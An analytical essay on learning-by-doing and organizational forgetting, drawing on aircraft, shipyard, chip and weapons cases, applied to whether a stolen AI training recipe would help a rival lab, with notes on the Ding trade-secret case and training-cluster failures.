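Benkard estimated a learning rate of 18 percent when he ignored forgetting and between 35 and 40 percent when he allowed for it. The lower rate is the fall in hours when cumulative output doubles, while the higher rate is the fall when the surviving stock of experience doubles, which takes much more production if some of that stock keeps disappearing.

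Suppose a factory makes ten planes a month, its true learning rate is 25 percent and λ is 0.95. Between the end of the sixth month and the end of the twelfth, cumulative output doubles from 60 planes to 120. The surviving stock of experience grows only from about 53 to 92, so hours per plane fall by 20 percent. An analyst who looked only at cumulative output would report a 20 percent learning curve and miss the forgetting. Benkard warns that military production data could fit a model with or without forgetting, because military output is usually smooth. This may be one reason why the older aircraft studies, which relied on such data, did not find forgetting.

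A wrong learning rate also leads to a wrong estimate of forgetting. If a factory stands idle for a year and its next plane takes 20 percent more hours than its last, a learning rate of 20 percent implies that it kept about 57 percent of its experience. A learning rate of 35 percent implies that it kept about 75 percent, because losing the same share of experience raises hours by more. Wright's 20 percent and Benkard's 0.96 come from different factories, so they should not be combined. An estimate of a rival's delay should take the learning rate and the forgetting rate from the same study.

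### Evidence that organizations forget less

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, reexamined the shipyards using records from the National Archives. He found much lower rates of forgetting than the 1990 study had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". With these records, he could account for changes in what each yard was building. Such changes could matter a great deal, since a yard that switches to a more difficult ship will need more hours even if it has forgotten nothing.

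César Hidalgo gives a less extreme version of Thompson's result. He says that Thompson found a loss of 3 to 6 percent a month, according to a quotation in kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. That would put λ between 0.94 and 0.97, close to Benkard's value. The figures are second-hand, and Thompson's own summary leaves open the possibility of no loss, so they are safer as a guide to how large the loss might be than as a best estimate.

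*Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, 2012) argues that simpler explanations account for aircraft costs at least as well as forgetting does. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. The three compared costs before and after strikes on the MD-80 and L-1011 production lines, as Clement (2011) describes in *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers did the strikers' work, so the people who ran the line stayed in practice.

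The three economists also built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft that airlines had grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may demand spare parts that the factory then has to take from unfinished planes. The model closely followed actual costs, including their rise when output increased, without relying on forgetting. When the economists applied the same model to the L-1011, they also found a smaller role for forgetting, though they had to use a substitute measure of parts shortages because Lockheed's figures were unavailable.

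### What could reconcile the estimates

| Estimate | Retention factor (λ) | Left after 3 months | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 study | 0.75 | 42% | 3% |
| L-1011 airliners | 0.96 | 88% | 61% |
| Liberty ships, archive data as Hidalgo reports them | 0.94 to 0.97 | 83% to 91% | 48% to 69% |
| Liberty ships, archive data if nothing fades | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The strike results are strong evidence against the 1990 estimate but only weak evidence against Benkard's. Benkard thinks Lockheed lost experience mainly through layoffs, departures and the reshuffling that followed, whereas after a strike the same people usually return to the same jobs. Even if a strike did as much damage as any other pause, his figures imply that three months without production would raise hours per plane by only about 8 percent, which could be described as a slight increase. Under the 1990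 estimate, with a retention factor of 0.75, the same pause would destroy more than half of the experience stock, and a quick return to normal costs would be very hard to explain.

Parts shortages are a bigger problem for Benkard. They seem most likely when a factory is trying to raise output quickly, which is what Lockheed was doing when its hours per plane peaked. Newspaper reports from the time suggested that the company found the increase very difficult. Benkard tested whether changes in the rate of output explained the extra hours and found that they did not once he allowed for forgetting. But neither he nor his critics had direct data on parts at Lockheed, so the L-1011 evidence cannot settle how much of the rise in hours was due to forgetting.

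Differences in what the factories were making may also explain some of the disagreement. Allowing for a new version of the L-1011 lowered Benkard's estimate of forgetting, and controlling for product mix may have lowered Thompson's. The evidence seems to support an annual loss of between nothing and half in these industries, and an estimate of 97 percent looks like a mistake.

The loss elsewhere is harder to estimate. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises. He points out that all three industries depend heavily on labour and have high turnover. He suggests that experience may persist differently in industries such as chemicals, where engineers improve the process by adjusting it. Some of those adjustments presumably stay in the equipment or software after the engineers leave.

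### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a US submarine-launched nuclear warhead. Its history shows what can happen when an organization stops making something altogether. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again.

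GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that the National Nuclear Security Administration no longer knew how to make a nuclear weapons material it had produced in the 1980s. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and by 2000 only a small pilot plant was left.

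NNSA recognized the danger early. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, and to practise in the pilot plant meanwhile. It also considered a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. NNSA also moved money away from the pilot plant and did less work there than it had planned. In March 2007 it discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead, due that September, was a year late. The problems cost $69 million, a third of which went on developing the substitute.

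The surviving records were not enough to reproduce Fogbank. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to which staff reconstructed the process from historical records. Their product differed from the original in an important way, and they had to revise the process before they could use it. Evidently they could not tell from the records which features of the old material mattered. A rival with a stolen training recipe could have a similar problem, though its instructions would probably be much more complete than NNSA's were.

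It is less clear how much of the delay came from lost knowledge. In a 2009 statement reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA described the difficulties as normal for a new production line making a complex material, though it accepted that retirements had made them worse. It said it had solved them all and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center interprets GAO's findings to mean that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. GAO's dates support this view, since the new plant opened about a year late and the warhead was also about a year late.

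However, the missed deadline does not measure how long relearning took. The plant opened around the spring of 2006, and the first refurbished warhead followed in September 2008. Even after practising in the pilot plant, NNSA needed about two and a half years, roughly what it had originally allowed. Better management would mostly have let the agency start relearning sooner.

Under the forgetting equation, an organization that makes nothing for ten years keeps less than 1 percent of its experience, even with a retention factor of 0.96. NNSA had lost a great deal, but it was better off than a beginner because it had some records and a pilot plant, and knew that the material could be made. The equation leaves out these advantages because it applies the same rate of loss to all experience, whereas a preserved document stays complete.

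### Forgetting when firms compete

*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) uses a mathematical model of competing firms, which gain know-how when they make sales and can lose it over time, to show that forgetting does more than cancel some learning. In the model, an industry with both learning and forgetting behaves differently from one in which firms just learn more slowly.

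In a model where firms learn but never forget, a laggard that keeps selling eventually learns all there is to learn, so the leader's advantage is temporary. Forgetting can stop the laggard from catching up, because a firm that sells too little loses know-how as fast as it gains it. The leader then has a reason to cut its prices, since each sale it wins adds to its own experience and denies some to its rival. In Besanko and colleagues' model, learning and forgetting together can produce aggressive pricing and lasting dominance by one firm, but learning alone can produce neither. The combination can also produce multiple equilibria, meaning that the same costs and demand can lead to more than one pattern of competition. Knowing how fast firms learn and forget may therefore not be enough to predict whether a leader stays ahead.

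As a rough illustration, the steady-state formula with a retention factor of 0.96 implies that a firm making eight planes a month approaches a stock of 200, while one making two approaches 50. At the learning rate Benkard estimated together with that retention factor, the smaller firm's planes would keep taking about 2.4 times as much labour as the larger firm's. If no experience faded, both firms' hours would keep falling, and the difference in hours per plane would shrink towards zero.

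AI laboratories can start a training run without first winning a customer, so the results about pricing may not apply to them. But how often each laboratory trains would still matter. If a rival can run large jobs as often as the incumbent, forgetting helps it catch up, because at a monthly retention factor of 0.96 the difference between their experience stocks halves every 17 months. A rival with enough chips for only one large run a year would lose about two fifths of what it learned before the next one, and an incumbent that trains more often could stay ahead indefinitely.

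## Where experience is held and how much of it reaches a latecomer

A latecomer may acquire some of what earlier producers learned, instead of learning everything through its own production. How much it acquires depends on where those producers kept their experience.

| Where the experience sits | Example from a factory | What a thief who copies only files gets |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | A welder can tell that a joint is going to crack | Nothing |
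| Routines | Everyone knows who checks what, and who may stop the line | Whatever part someone wrote down |
| Equipment and layout | A frame holds each part at the right angle | Drawings and settings, but not the equipment |
| Written records | Engineers keep process sheets and fault reports | All of it |
| The product | A redesigned part is easier to fit | The design |

A lesson can move from a worker to a work routine and then into a design. A welder may notice that a joint keeps cracking, a foreman may then change the order of the work, and an engineer may later redesign the joint so that it no longer cracks. Anyone who copies the new design gets the lesson without any contact with the welder. Code is harder to categorize, because a script that detects a failing processor does the job of factory equipment, but a thief can copy it perfectly.

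### The second shift at a car plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, had unusually good evidence on where a factory's experience is held. They studied about 190,000 cars that one plant assembled in a single production year. The company had just redesigned the model, rearranged the assembly line and organized the workers into teams, so in many ways the plant was starting again. Its equipment then hardly changed all year, which avoids the main difficulty with the Liberty ship studies, where gains from new cranes could be mistaken for gains from experience.

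In mid-August, when production began in earnest, the plant recorded about 70 defects per car. Eight weeks later it recorded about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. Defects fell by about 19 percent each time the number of cars built doubled. They fell so fast in the first eight weeks because cumulative output grew a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings. An AI laboratory that finishes a few large training runs a year cannot double its experience that often, at least if it counts experience in runs.

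Seven weeks after the first shift started, the company added a second, whose workers were new to the line and had spent one week watching the first shift at their stations. The second shift began at or below the defect rate the first had reached by then, and over the year it averaged 5 to 10 percent fewer defects. If the skill had resided in the first shift's workers, the newcomers should have started near the first shift's initial 70 defects per car. Levitt and colleagues doubt that the first shift taught them everything in that one week, since the knowledge had taken much longer to build up and even perfect teaching would only have made the two shifts equal.

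Two other findings suggest that the knowledge was not held mainly by the workers. A fifth of the assembly stations produced more than 80 percent of the defects, and a station that did badly on one shift tended to do badly on the other, when different people worked there. The researchers also estimate that keeping absences all year as low as in the plant's better-attended periods would have reduced defects by only about 1 percent. They conclude that the gains were held in the plant's equipment and organization.

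Workers still noticed many of the problems. Each team listed its problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers addressed the ones worth fixing. If someone complained about a badly placed tool and the managers moved it, everyone who used that station afterwards benefited, including people hired later.

The plant's experience helped much less with new versions of the car, and experienced workers building an unfamiliar version did worse than new workers building a familiar one. The second version, introduced 17 weeks into the year, started with many more defects than the first version had by then and needed four weeks to catch up. Although the third was a specialized variant of the first, it had about 16 defects per car over the last 12 weeks of the year, against about 8 for the others. While the plant was starting up the third version, defects on the first rose by almost 30 percent,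 perhaps because the people who solved problems were busy elsewhere. Benkard found a similar limit at Lockheed, where experience building one version of an airliner only partly carried over to another.

### Shipyards that started late

Because the two shifts shared a building, managers and tools, they are a weaker guide to how experience passes between organizations than the wartime shipyards, which shared only a customer and a standard design.

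Argote, Beckman and Epple tested whether experience transferred between shipyards in their 1990 study of the Liberty yards. They found that yards that started later began with higher productivity than the early yards had, but once running, they gained nothing measurable from ships later built at other yards. One plausible reason is that a new yard can adopt the best known methods while it is still choosing its layout and training its staff, whereas a running yard has to interrupt production to change its methods.

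This evidence is fairly weak. The late-start advantage does not appear in the study's annual data, and the study's estimate that a yard forgets nearly everything within a year is implausible. Equipment could also explain the result, since Thompson showed that its effects can be mistaken for learning in the Liberty data. Calship added much of its equipment after it had started building, whereas a later yard could have had it from the start. The later yard would still have Calship and other early yards to thank for knowing what to buy, but it could have learned that by looking at them.

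Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, studied wartime shipbuilding and found that learning from other yards was a significant source of productivity growth and may have contributed more than a yard's own experience. Yet each yard's effect on the others was small by a standard measure of how much one producer's learning benefits the rest.

Both findings can be true because a yard had many others to learn from. Suppose a yard had built 50 ships and the others had built 950, and it learned a tenth as much from each of theirs as from one of its own. It would have gained the equivalent of 95 ships of experience from the other yards, nearly twice what it gained from its own 50. A study of 13 yards could easily miss an effect that small per ship, so the two papers may disagree less than they seem to.

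### Memory chips

The shipyards were all building for a government at war and had little reason to hide their methods from one another. Chipmakers compete, so one might expect them to learn less from each other. Chipmaking, like AI training, depends less on manual skill than shipbuilding does. As much as 90 percent of a new chip's early output may be unusable, but this share can fall below 10 percent with experience.

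Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers. They had quarterly shipments for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumption about how the firms competed. They defined each firm's experience as

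E = own output + α × output of other firms in the same country + γ × output of firms abroad

where each output is the total made so far. If α and γ are both zero, a firm learns only from its own production. If both are 1, it learns as much from a competitor's chip as from its own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so another firm's chip counted for a little under a third as much as the firm's own, and national borders made no clear difference. Costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of this combined experience.

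The rest of the world had usually made over three times as many chips as any one firm, so a firm got more of its total experience from others than from its own production. This outside experience would help a newcomer a great deal. Suppose four firms have each made 100 million chips and a fifth is about to start. If a chip made by another firm counts for 0.3 of a firm's own, each veteran has experience equivalent to making 190 million chips, and the newcomer starts with the equivalent of 120 million. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the newcomer's costs would be only about 16 percent higher than a veteran's. This probably understates the newcomer's disadvantage, because the formula treats outside experience as useful to a firm that has never run a production line, while the estimates come from firms that were already running one.

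The estimates also depend on the method. If customers respond less to price than Irwin and Klenow assumed, the weight on other firms' chips drops to about 0.2, and if they respond more, it rises to nearly 0.4. Allowing for steady progress over time lowers the learning rate for the one-megabit chip from 18 percent to about 1 percent and raises the rate for the four-megabit chip from 19 percent to about 32 percent. The average falls only from 20 percent to 18 percent, but most of the separate estimates change considerably.

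Irwin and Klenow could not identify how the experience passed between firms. They tested whether joint-venture partners learned more from each other than from outsiders, but the results were too imprecise to tell. The firms may have learned through joint ventures, from engineers who changed jobs, or through engineers at different companies trading information. All of these routes involve people who know the process and are willing to talk about it.

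The paper's review of the industry gives several examples of experience moving with its owner's help. Japan's state-owned telephone company passed chip designs and production technology to other Japanese firms at little cost. IBM engineers wrote that their plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compared the causes of faulty chips, and that yields rose at both after "hard work on both sides of the ocean". The economist John Tilton wrote in 1971 that some know-how could move to another plant "only with technical assistance from the firm having the know-how".

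A firm can lose knowledge even when it moves its own process to another plant. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it. The study also finds that yields improve because firms deliberately work on them, not automatically as they make more chips. A rival could therefore learn faster by assigning more engineers to the problem, though it would still need production to generate the faults they study.

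Experience with one generation of DRAM rarely helped much with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it carried over to an economically important degree in only two of seven cases, from the 4-kilobit chip to the 16-kilobit and from the 256-kilobit to the one-megabit. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, seven firms that had never made DRAM entered successfully, and five firms left. If AI training were like this, an incumbent's experience with older models would give it little protection against newcomers.

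However, Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found the opposite for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. Carry-over between generations was widespread, although a firm's own production was still its main source of learning, as in DRAM. Since two kinds of memory chip can differ this much, neither result is strong evidence about whether experience with one AI model helps with the next.

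### The copied bomber

The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber without help from the United States, which had turned down Soviet requests for the aircraft. In 1944, three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet government kept them. By the usual account, Stalin ordered an exact copy in June 1945 and gave the designer Andrei Tupolev two years to get it flying. Tupolev's engineers took one plane apart and drew every piece, used another for test flights, and kept the third whole for reference.

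The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949. Soviet factories built about 850 before production ended in 1952.

Having the captured planes saved the engineers most of the big design decisions. Tupolev had been working on a heavy bomber of his own, but he could not be sure that its pressurized cabins or remotely controlled guns would work. The captured planes showed him a combination that did, down to the dimensions of each part.

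Engineers cannot tell from a finished part how its maker produced the metal, or how a factory can turn out hundreds of identical copies. American mills rolled aluminium in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills used millimetres, so the engineers had to choose a new thickness for each panel and check that the plane would still be strong and light enough. Suppliers had to learn to make unfamiliar materials, instruments and electronics. The Soviet Union used its own types of engines and guns, and there were engine and propeller failures during the test flights.

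The original had taken about as long. The US Army ordered the first B-29 prototypes in August 1940, one flew in September 1942, and the bomber went into combat in June 1944. Both countries took about two years to get from the order to the first flight and roughly two more to get the aircraft into service. The captured planes may still have saved Tupolev a lot of time, since Boeing had a stronger supply industry and had begun design work before the order. Nobody knows how long Tupolev would have needed without them. But he did not finish much faster than Boeing, even with a complete working example and the full support of the state.

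Soviet industry had already built warplanes in huge numbers during the war and produced the American DC-3 airliner under licence. It mainly lacked experience with this kind of aircraft and with the industries that supplied its parts. A country that had never mass-produced aircraft would surely have taken longer, if it had managed at all.

### Documents without help from their owner

A rival that steals a training recipe is worse off than the car plant's second shift, which got a working line, its managers and a week beside the people already running it. The rival gets only what the incumbent has put into files. If the incumbent's engineers fix problems by changing code, much as the plant's managers changed the stations, those files may hold much of what the incumbent has learned, and hiring a few of its veterans would add less than one might expect. If the fixes are mostly changes in who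 watches what and who decides, the files may contain little about them.

The shipyard evidence suggests that the timing of a theft matters. If latecomers gain most while they are still choosing their equipment and methods, a stolen recipe would be worth more to a rival that has not yet ordered its cluster than to one already running its cluster. A single theft also provides only the lessons recorded up to that day. The wartime yards could keep learning from one another as long as they were all building, but a thief has to steal again or learn the rest itself.

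The figure of about 0.3 from the chip industry includes everything that passed between firms through hiring, partnerships and conversation, so it does not show that a thief would get a third of the incumbent's experience. Documents alone might carry less, while a complete stolen codebase could hold much more detail than one chipmaker normally gets from another. The chip evidence does make it unlikely that a latecomer would start from nothing in an industry where several firms are already doing the same work, even if it stole no files.

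The Tu-4 is the closest of these cases to a theft. A stolen recipe resembles the drawings that Tupolev's engineers had to make from the captured planes, so a thief would skip that stage. The recipe would also record the order of the steps, which the planes could not show. Code is easier to reproduce than aluminium, provided the rival has similar chips. These differences suggest a shorter delay than the four years between Stalin's order and the Tu-4's entry into service. They would help less with getting many unfamiliar parts to work together reliably, which took Soviet industry so long and is also a problem in a large training cluster.

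## What a stolen recipe contains and what it leaves out

The second premise in the case for a barrier is that the material a thief takes does not contain the laboratory's operating experience. Whether that is true depends on what is taken. Years of engineering records may contain a great deal of it, while a sentence overheard at a party contains none.

### Ideas, recipes and shelf life

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND wrote their 2026 study to help AI companies protect "algorithmic insights". The study defines these as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition covers working implementations as well as ideas, including complete training pipelines and knowledge that exists only in an engineer's memory. It excludes chips, raw data, finished weights and general knowledge that is already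 public.

How easily an insight leaks depends partly on its size, since a person can memorize a short idea but not tens of thousands of lines of code. It also depends on the medium. A training recipe may exist as code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads, and a thief can try to steal it from any of them. Two other factors are how many employees need the insight for their work and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model.

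The insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it works on other models and chips. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before the field moves past it or somebody else discovers it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a recipe that needs a quarter of the usual computing power would be ordinary after about 16 months.

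They see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, because some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to leak in a phone call. Operating experience is probably easier to protect, because it consists of many small details, and stealing much of it requires a large theft, which is harder to carry out.

According to the study, a thief who lacks the computing power, data or engineering talent to use a stolen recipe could still sell it to someone who has them. The study deliberately does not estimate how much any particular theft would help. It therefore supports the idea that a rival needs more than the recipe, but it doesn't show how long a rival with plenty of chips and little experience would take to use one.

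### Five kinds of theft

The table lists what a rival would probably get from five kinds of theft. The entries are inferences from how training works, not measurements.

| What the thief gets | Operating experience that comes with it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An idea, overheard | The knowledge that a method works | Almost everything else |
| A document of settings | The values and schedules that worked | The alternatives that failed, and the software to run the job |
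| Code and configurations | Automatic checks, restart rules and past fixes | The reasons for them, and whatever people do by hand |
| Incident logs and operating manuals | Past faults, and how operators diagnosed them | Practice, and judgments that nobody wrote down |
| Continuing access | Each new fix, often with the discussion behind it | Practice, and help with faults on the rival's own cluster |

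The differences show up when something goes wrong. During training, operators watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. It should fall over time but sometimes jumps. The jump may be harmless, or it may come from a bug, a failing chip or a bad stretch of data.

A rival that has only overheard an idea can't tell whether its own settings caused the jump. A document listing the original settings lets it rule that out, at least if its hardware is similar. But such a document usually includes only the settings that were finally chosen. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, a figure that excludes its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. A rival that stole the final settings would avoid the cost of those experiments, but wouldn't know which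 nearby settings had failed. That becomes a problem when the rival has to change something, for instance because its chips have less memory.

Code holds more experience, because engineers turn what they learn into software. For example, an incumbent's code might restart a job whenever a machine has not responded for ten minutes. A rival who steals the code gets that limit, but it suits the incumbent's cluster. If the rival has slower storage, healthy machines may need twelve minutes to load a checkpoint, and the code would keep restarting a healthy job. Someone who knew the reason for the limit would raise it at once, but a newcomer might spend days looking for a broken machine.

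Incident logs can supply some of those reasons. They can also help operators decide how to respond to an odd loss curve. Suppose half of all jumps in the loss are harmless and correct themselves within six hours, and halting the run to investigate takes 12 hours. Operators who halt at every jump lose 12 hours per jump. If they wait six hours and halt only when the loss has not recovered, they lose nothing on the harmless jumps and 18 hours on the others, an average of nine. If they wait a full day, the average rises to 18 hours. The best policy depends on how quickly harmless jumps recover, and a rival could learn that from a few dozen old loss curves without training anything.

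People are more likely to record a fault than a false alarm. An engineer who looks at an alarm, recognizes it as harmless and goes back to bed may write nothing down. The logs would then make alarms look more serious than they are, and a rival that relied on the logs would halt training too often.

With continuing access, a thief could read the incumbent's code changes and internal messages as engineers write them, so it would not have to steal again to keep up. The thief might also see engineers arguing about whether a jump in the loss is a bug, which would show their judgment about as well as a written record can. But the thief can't ask the engineers questions, and they aren't working on the faults in the rival's training runs. The access may also end without warning if the incumbent discovers it.

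Premise 2 is therefore close to true for an idea or a document of settings, doubtful for a full codebase, and weakest for continuing access. These thefts can happen in any order. For example, a spy inside the operations team might take years of incident logs without ever seeing the model's architecture.

### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft of this kind concerns material about running AI clusters, which a training recipe might leave out. Linwei Ding, the Google employee who took files out through Apple Notes, joined the company in 2019 to work on the software in its supercomputing data centers, including software that helped GPUs run efficiently. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. By the end of May 2023 he had founded a company in China,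 Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing clusters that train large models.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had repeatedly told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He had also sent a Zhisuan chat group a document claiming experience with Google's platform of ten thousand processors and adding that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

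In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned Ding's espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The government has appealed over the espionage charges (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

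Google had clearly written down a great deal about how its clusters work, but the case may be weaker evidence against premise 2 than it first seems. The software secrets in the charges are design documents, and none of the seven categories lists source code. A design document explains what a program should do and how its parts fit together, but it may not include what engineers later learned by running the program. Two categories do cover the operation of Google's chip systems as well as their design, so Ding probably took some operating knowledge too.

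Much of the material also concerned Google's own chips, which Ding's company could not simply have bought. The documents on GPU systems would have transferred more easily, since Google buys its GPUs from another company.

The lawyers argued about almost exactly this question. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer compared his documents to a single piece of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions Google had spent on infrastructure. A technical expert for the defence testified that the documents would not let anyone replicate Google's technology, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The prosecutors answered that the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Both claims could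 be true, since a set of drawings can save years of design and still not be enough to build the thing. The verdict doesn't settle the matter, because information can be valuable enough to be a trade secret without being enough to replicate the technology.

Ding gave experience a larger role in his pitch than the prosecutors did. He told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's system. He was raising money and, according to prosecutors, had lied about his credentials, so the number is worthless as evidence. Still, he would have had little reason to advertise himself if the documents were enough. He had worked on this software for more than four years, so even a successful copy by him would not have shown what a rival could do with the files alone.

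No successful copy is known. The FBI seized Ding's devices in January 2024, six weeks after he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing, and his lawyers told the jury that he had never used the files. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, but it is unclear whether the platform ever ran at anything like Google's scale. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling, which calls the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A state with its own clusters and engineers might have made much better use of the same documents.

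### If there are few secrets to steal

A leading laboratory may not have many decisive secrets. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Buck and Anders doubt that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". They point out that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed models even though their developers had less computing power and worse data. With equal resources they would presumably be closer still, which leaves little room for secret methods to give closed models a large advantage.

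Buck, a well-connected outside researcher, also guesses in the essay that the information he would get by working inside an AI company would help him make AI safer about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future would. This figure doesn't measure what a rival would gain from a theft, because a rival trying to train a model would want the details of settings and architecture that Buck considers mostly unimportant for safety work.

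Buck and Anders give two examples of important secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI also kept its o1 model, which was much better than earlier models in some areas, secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders suspect that there are fewer such secrets now, but they expect the leading company to become more secretive if AI starts to speed up its research.

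The main weakness in their argument is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They acknowledge in a footnote that open-weight developers probably did a lot of it, so the small gap in ability between those developers' models and the leaders' understates how far behind the developers' methods are. If so, these developers are keeping up partly by learning from the leaders' finished models, and a stolen recipe could still be very valuable to them.

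DeepSeek's success is hard to interpret for the same reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as a case where better methods made up for a shortage of chips, since its models rivalled leading US ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power. But they count distillation among those methods. DeepSeek also wasn't a beginner with a good recipe, since analysts put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

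Suppose Buck and Anders are right that secret methods matter little. If a laboratory has chips and data similar to the leader's, knows the public methods, does not distil other models, and still trails by a year, then execution accounts for most of the lead. A thief who took only the recipe would then gain little.

If another experienced laboratory trails the leader by only a month or two, a thief can gain little from the leader's small lead, and the leader's experience gives it little advantage over other experienced laboratories. A rival that has never run a large cluster could still be far behind all of them. It could already get most of the recipe from published papers and open-weight models, so a theft would not remove its main handicap, which is inexperience.

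If distillation explains why the followers are close, neither conclusion is safe. The leader could be well ahead in methods, execution or both, and the followers' models would look much the same. A better test would measure how much computing power a follower needs to match the leader without using the leader's outputs. If the follower needed far more than the leader did, it would be missing either the recipe or the skill to carry it out, but the test wouldn't show which.

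## What operators learn by running large training jobs

Premise 1 is that organizations get better at large training runs by doing them. Meta, ByteDance and Alibaba have published figures on how often their big jobs fail and how much time the failures waste. Readers can use these figures to check whether each company improved, but it is harder to tell whether practice was the reason.

### What goes wrong

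Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pre-training of the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times over a 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for instance to update firmware. It attributed about 78 percent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, mostly in the GPUs.

Even when a dead GPU or a broken network link crashes a job with an error message, the message may come from a machine other than the one that failed. *Enhancing Large-Scale AI Training Efficiency* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a job on 4,096 GPUs at Alibaba that crashed 40 times in a month. Seven in eight of the crashes appeared to users as an error in NCCL, the software library GPUs use to exchange results. When one process dies, for whatever reason, the others stop getting replies from it and report a communication failure.

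A job can also hang, meaning it stops making progress without any error. In one example from *Mycroft* (2025), a single data exchange gets stuck and leaves GPUs idle until somebody notices. Hangs made up about 10 percent of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted at ByteDance.

Slow machines are harder to spot than failed ones because the job keeps running, but one slow machine holds up thousands of others at every step. According to *MegaScale* (2024), which describes ByteDance's system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs, about 0.5 percent of machines were substantially slower than the rest, though engineers had seen no clear difference when they tested GPUs one at a time. ByteDance's jobs also slowed down gradually over a run. Engineers eventually blamed code that ran at irregular times on different machines, such as the routine that clears unused memory, so some machine was always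 late.

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error. Since the machines combine their results at every step, one wrong number can spread to the whole model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) says Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to this, while Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini training. Wan and colleagues found that the chipmaker's diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of cases.

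Meta had more of these faults on a later job with about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 37 interruptions to corrupted or impossible numbers. Seven servers caused all of them, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 adjacent parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped in value. The engineers worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

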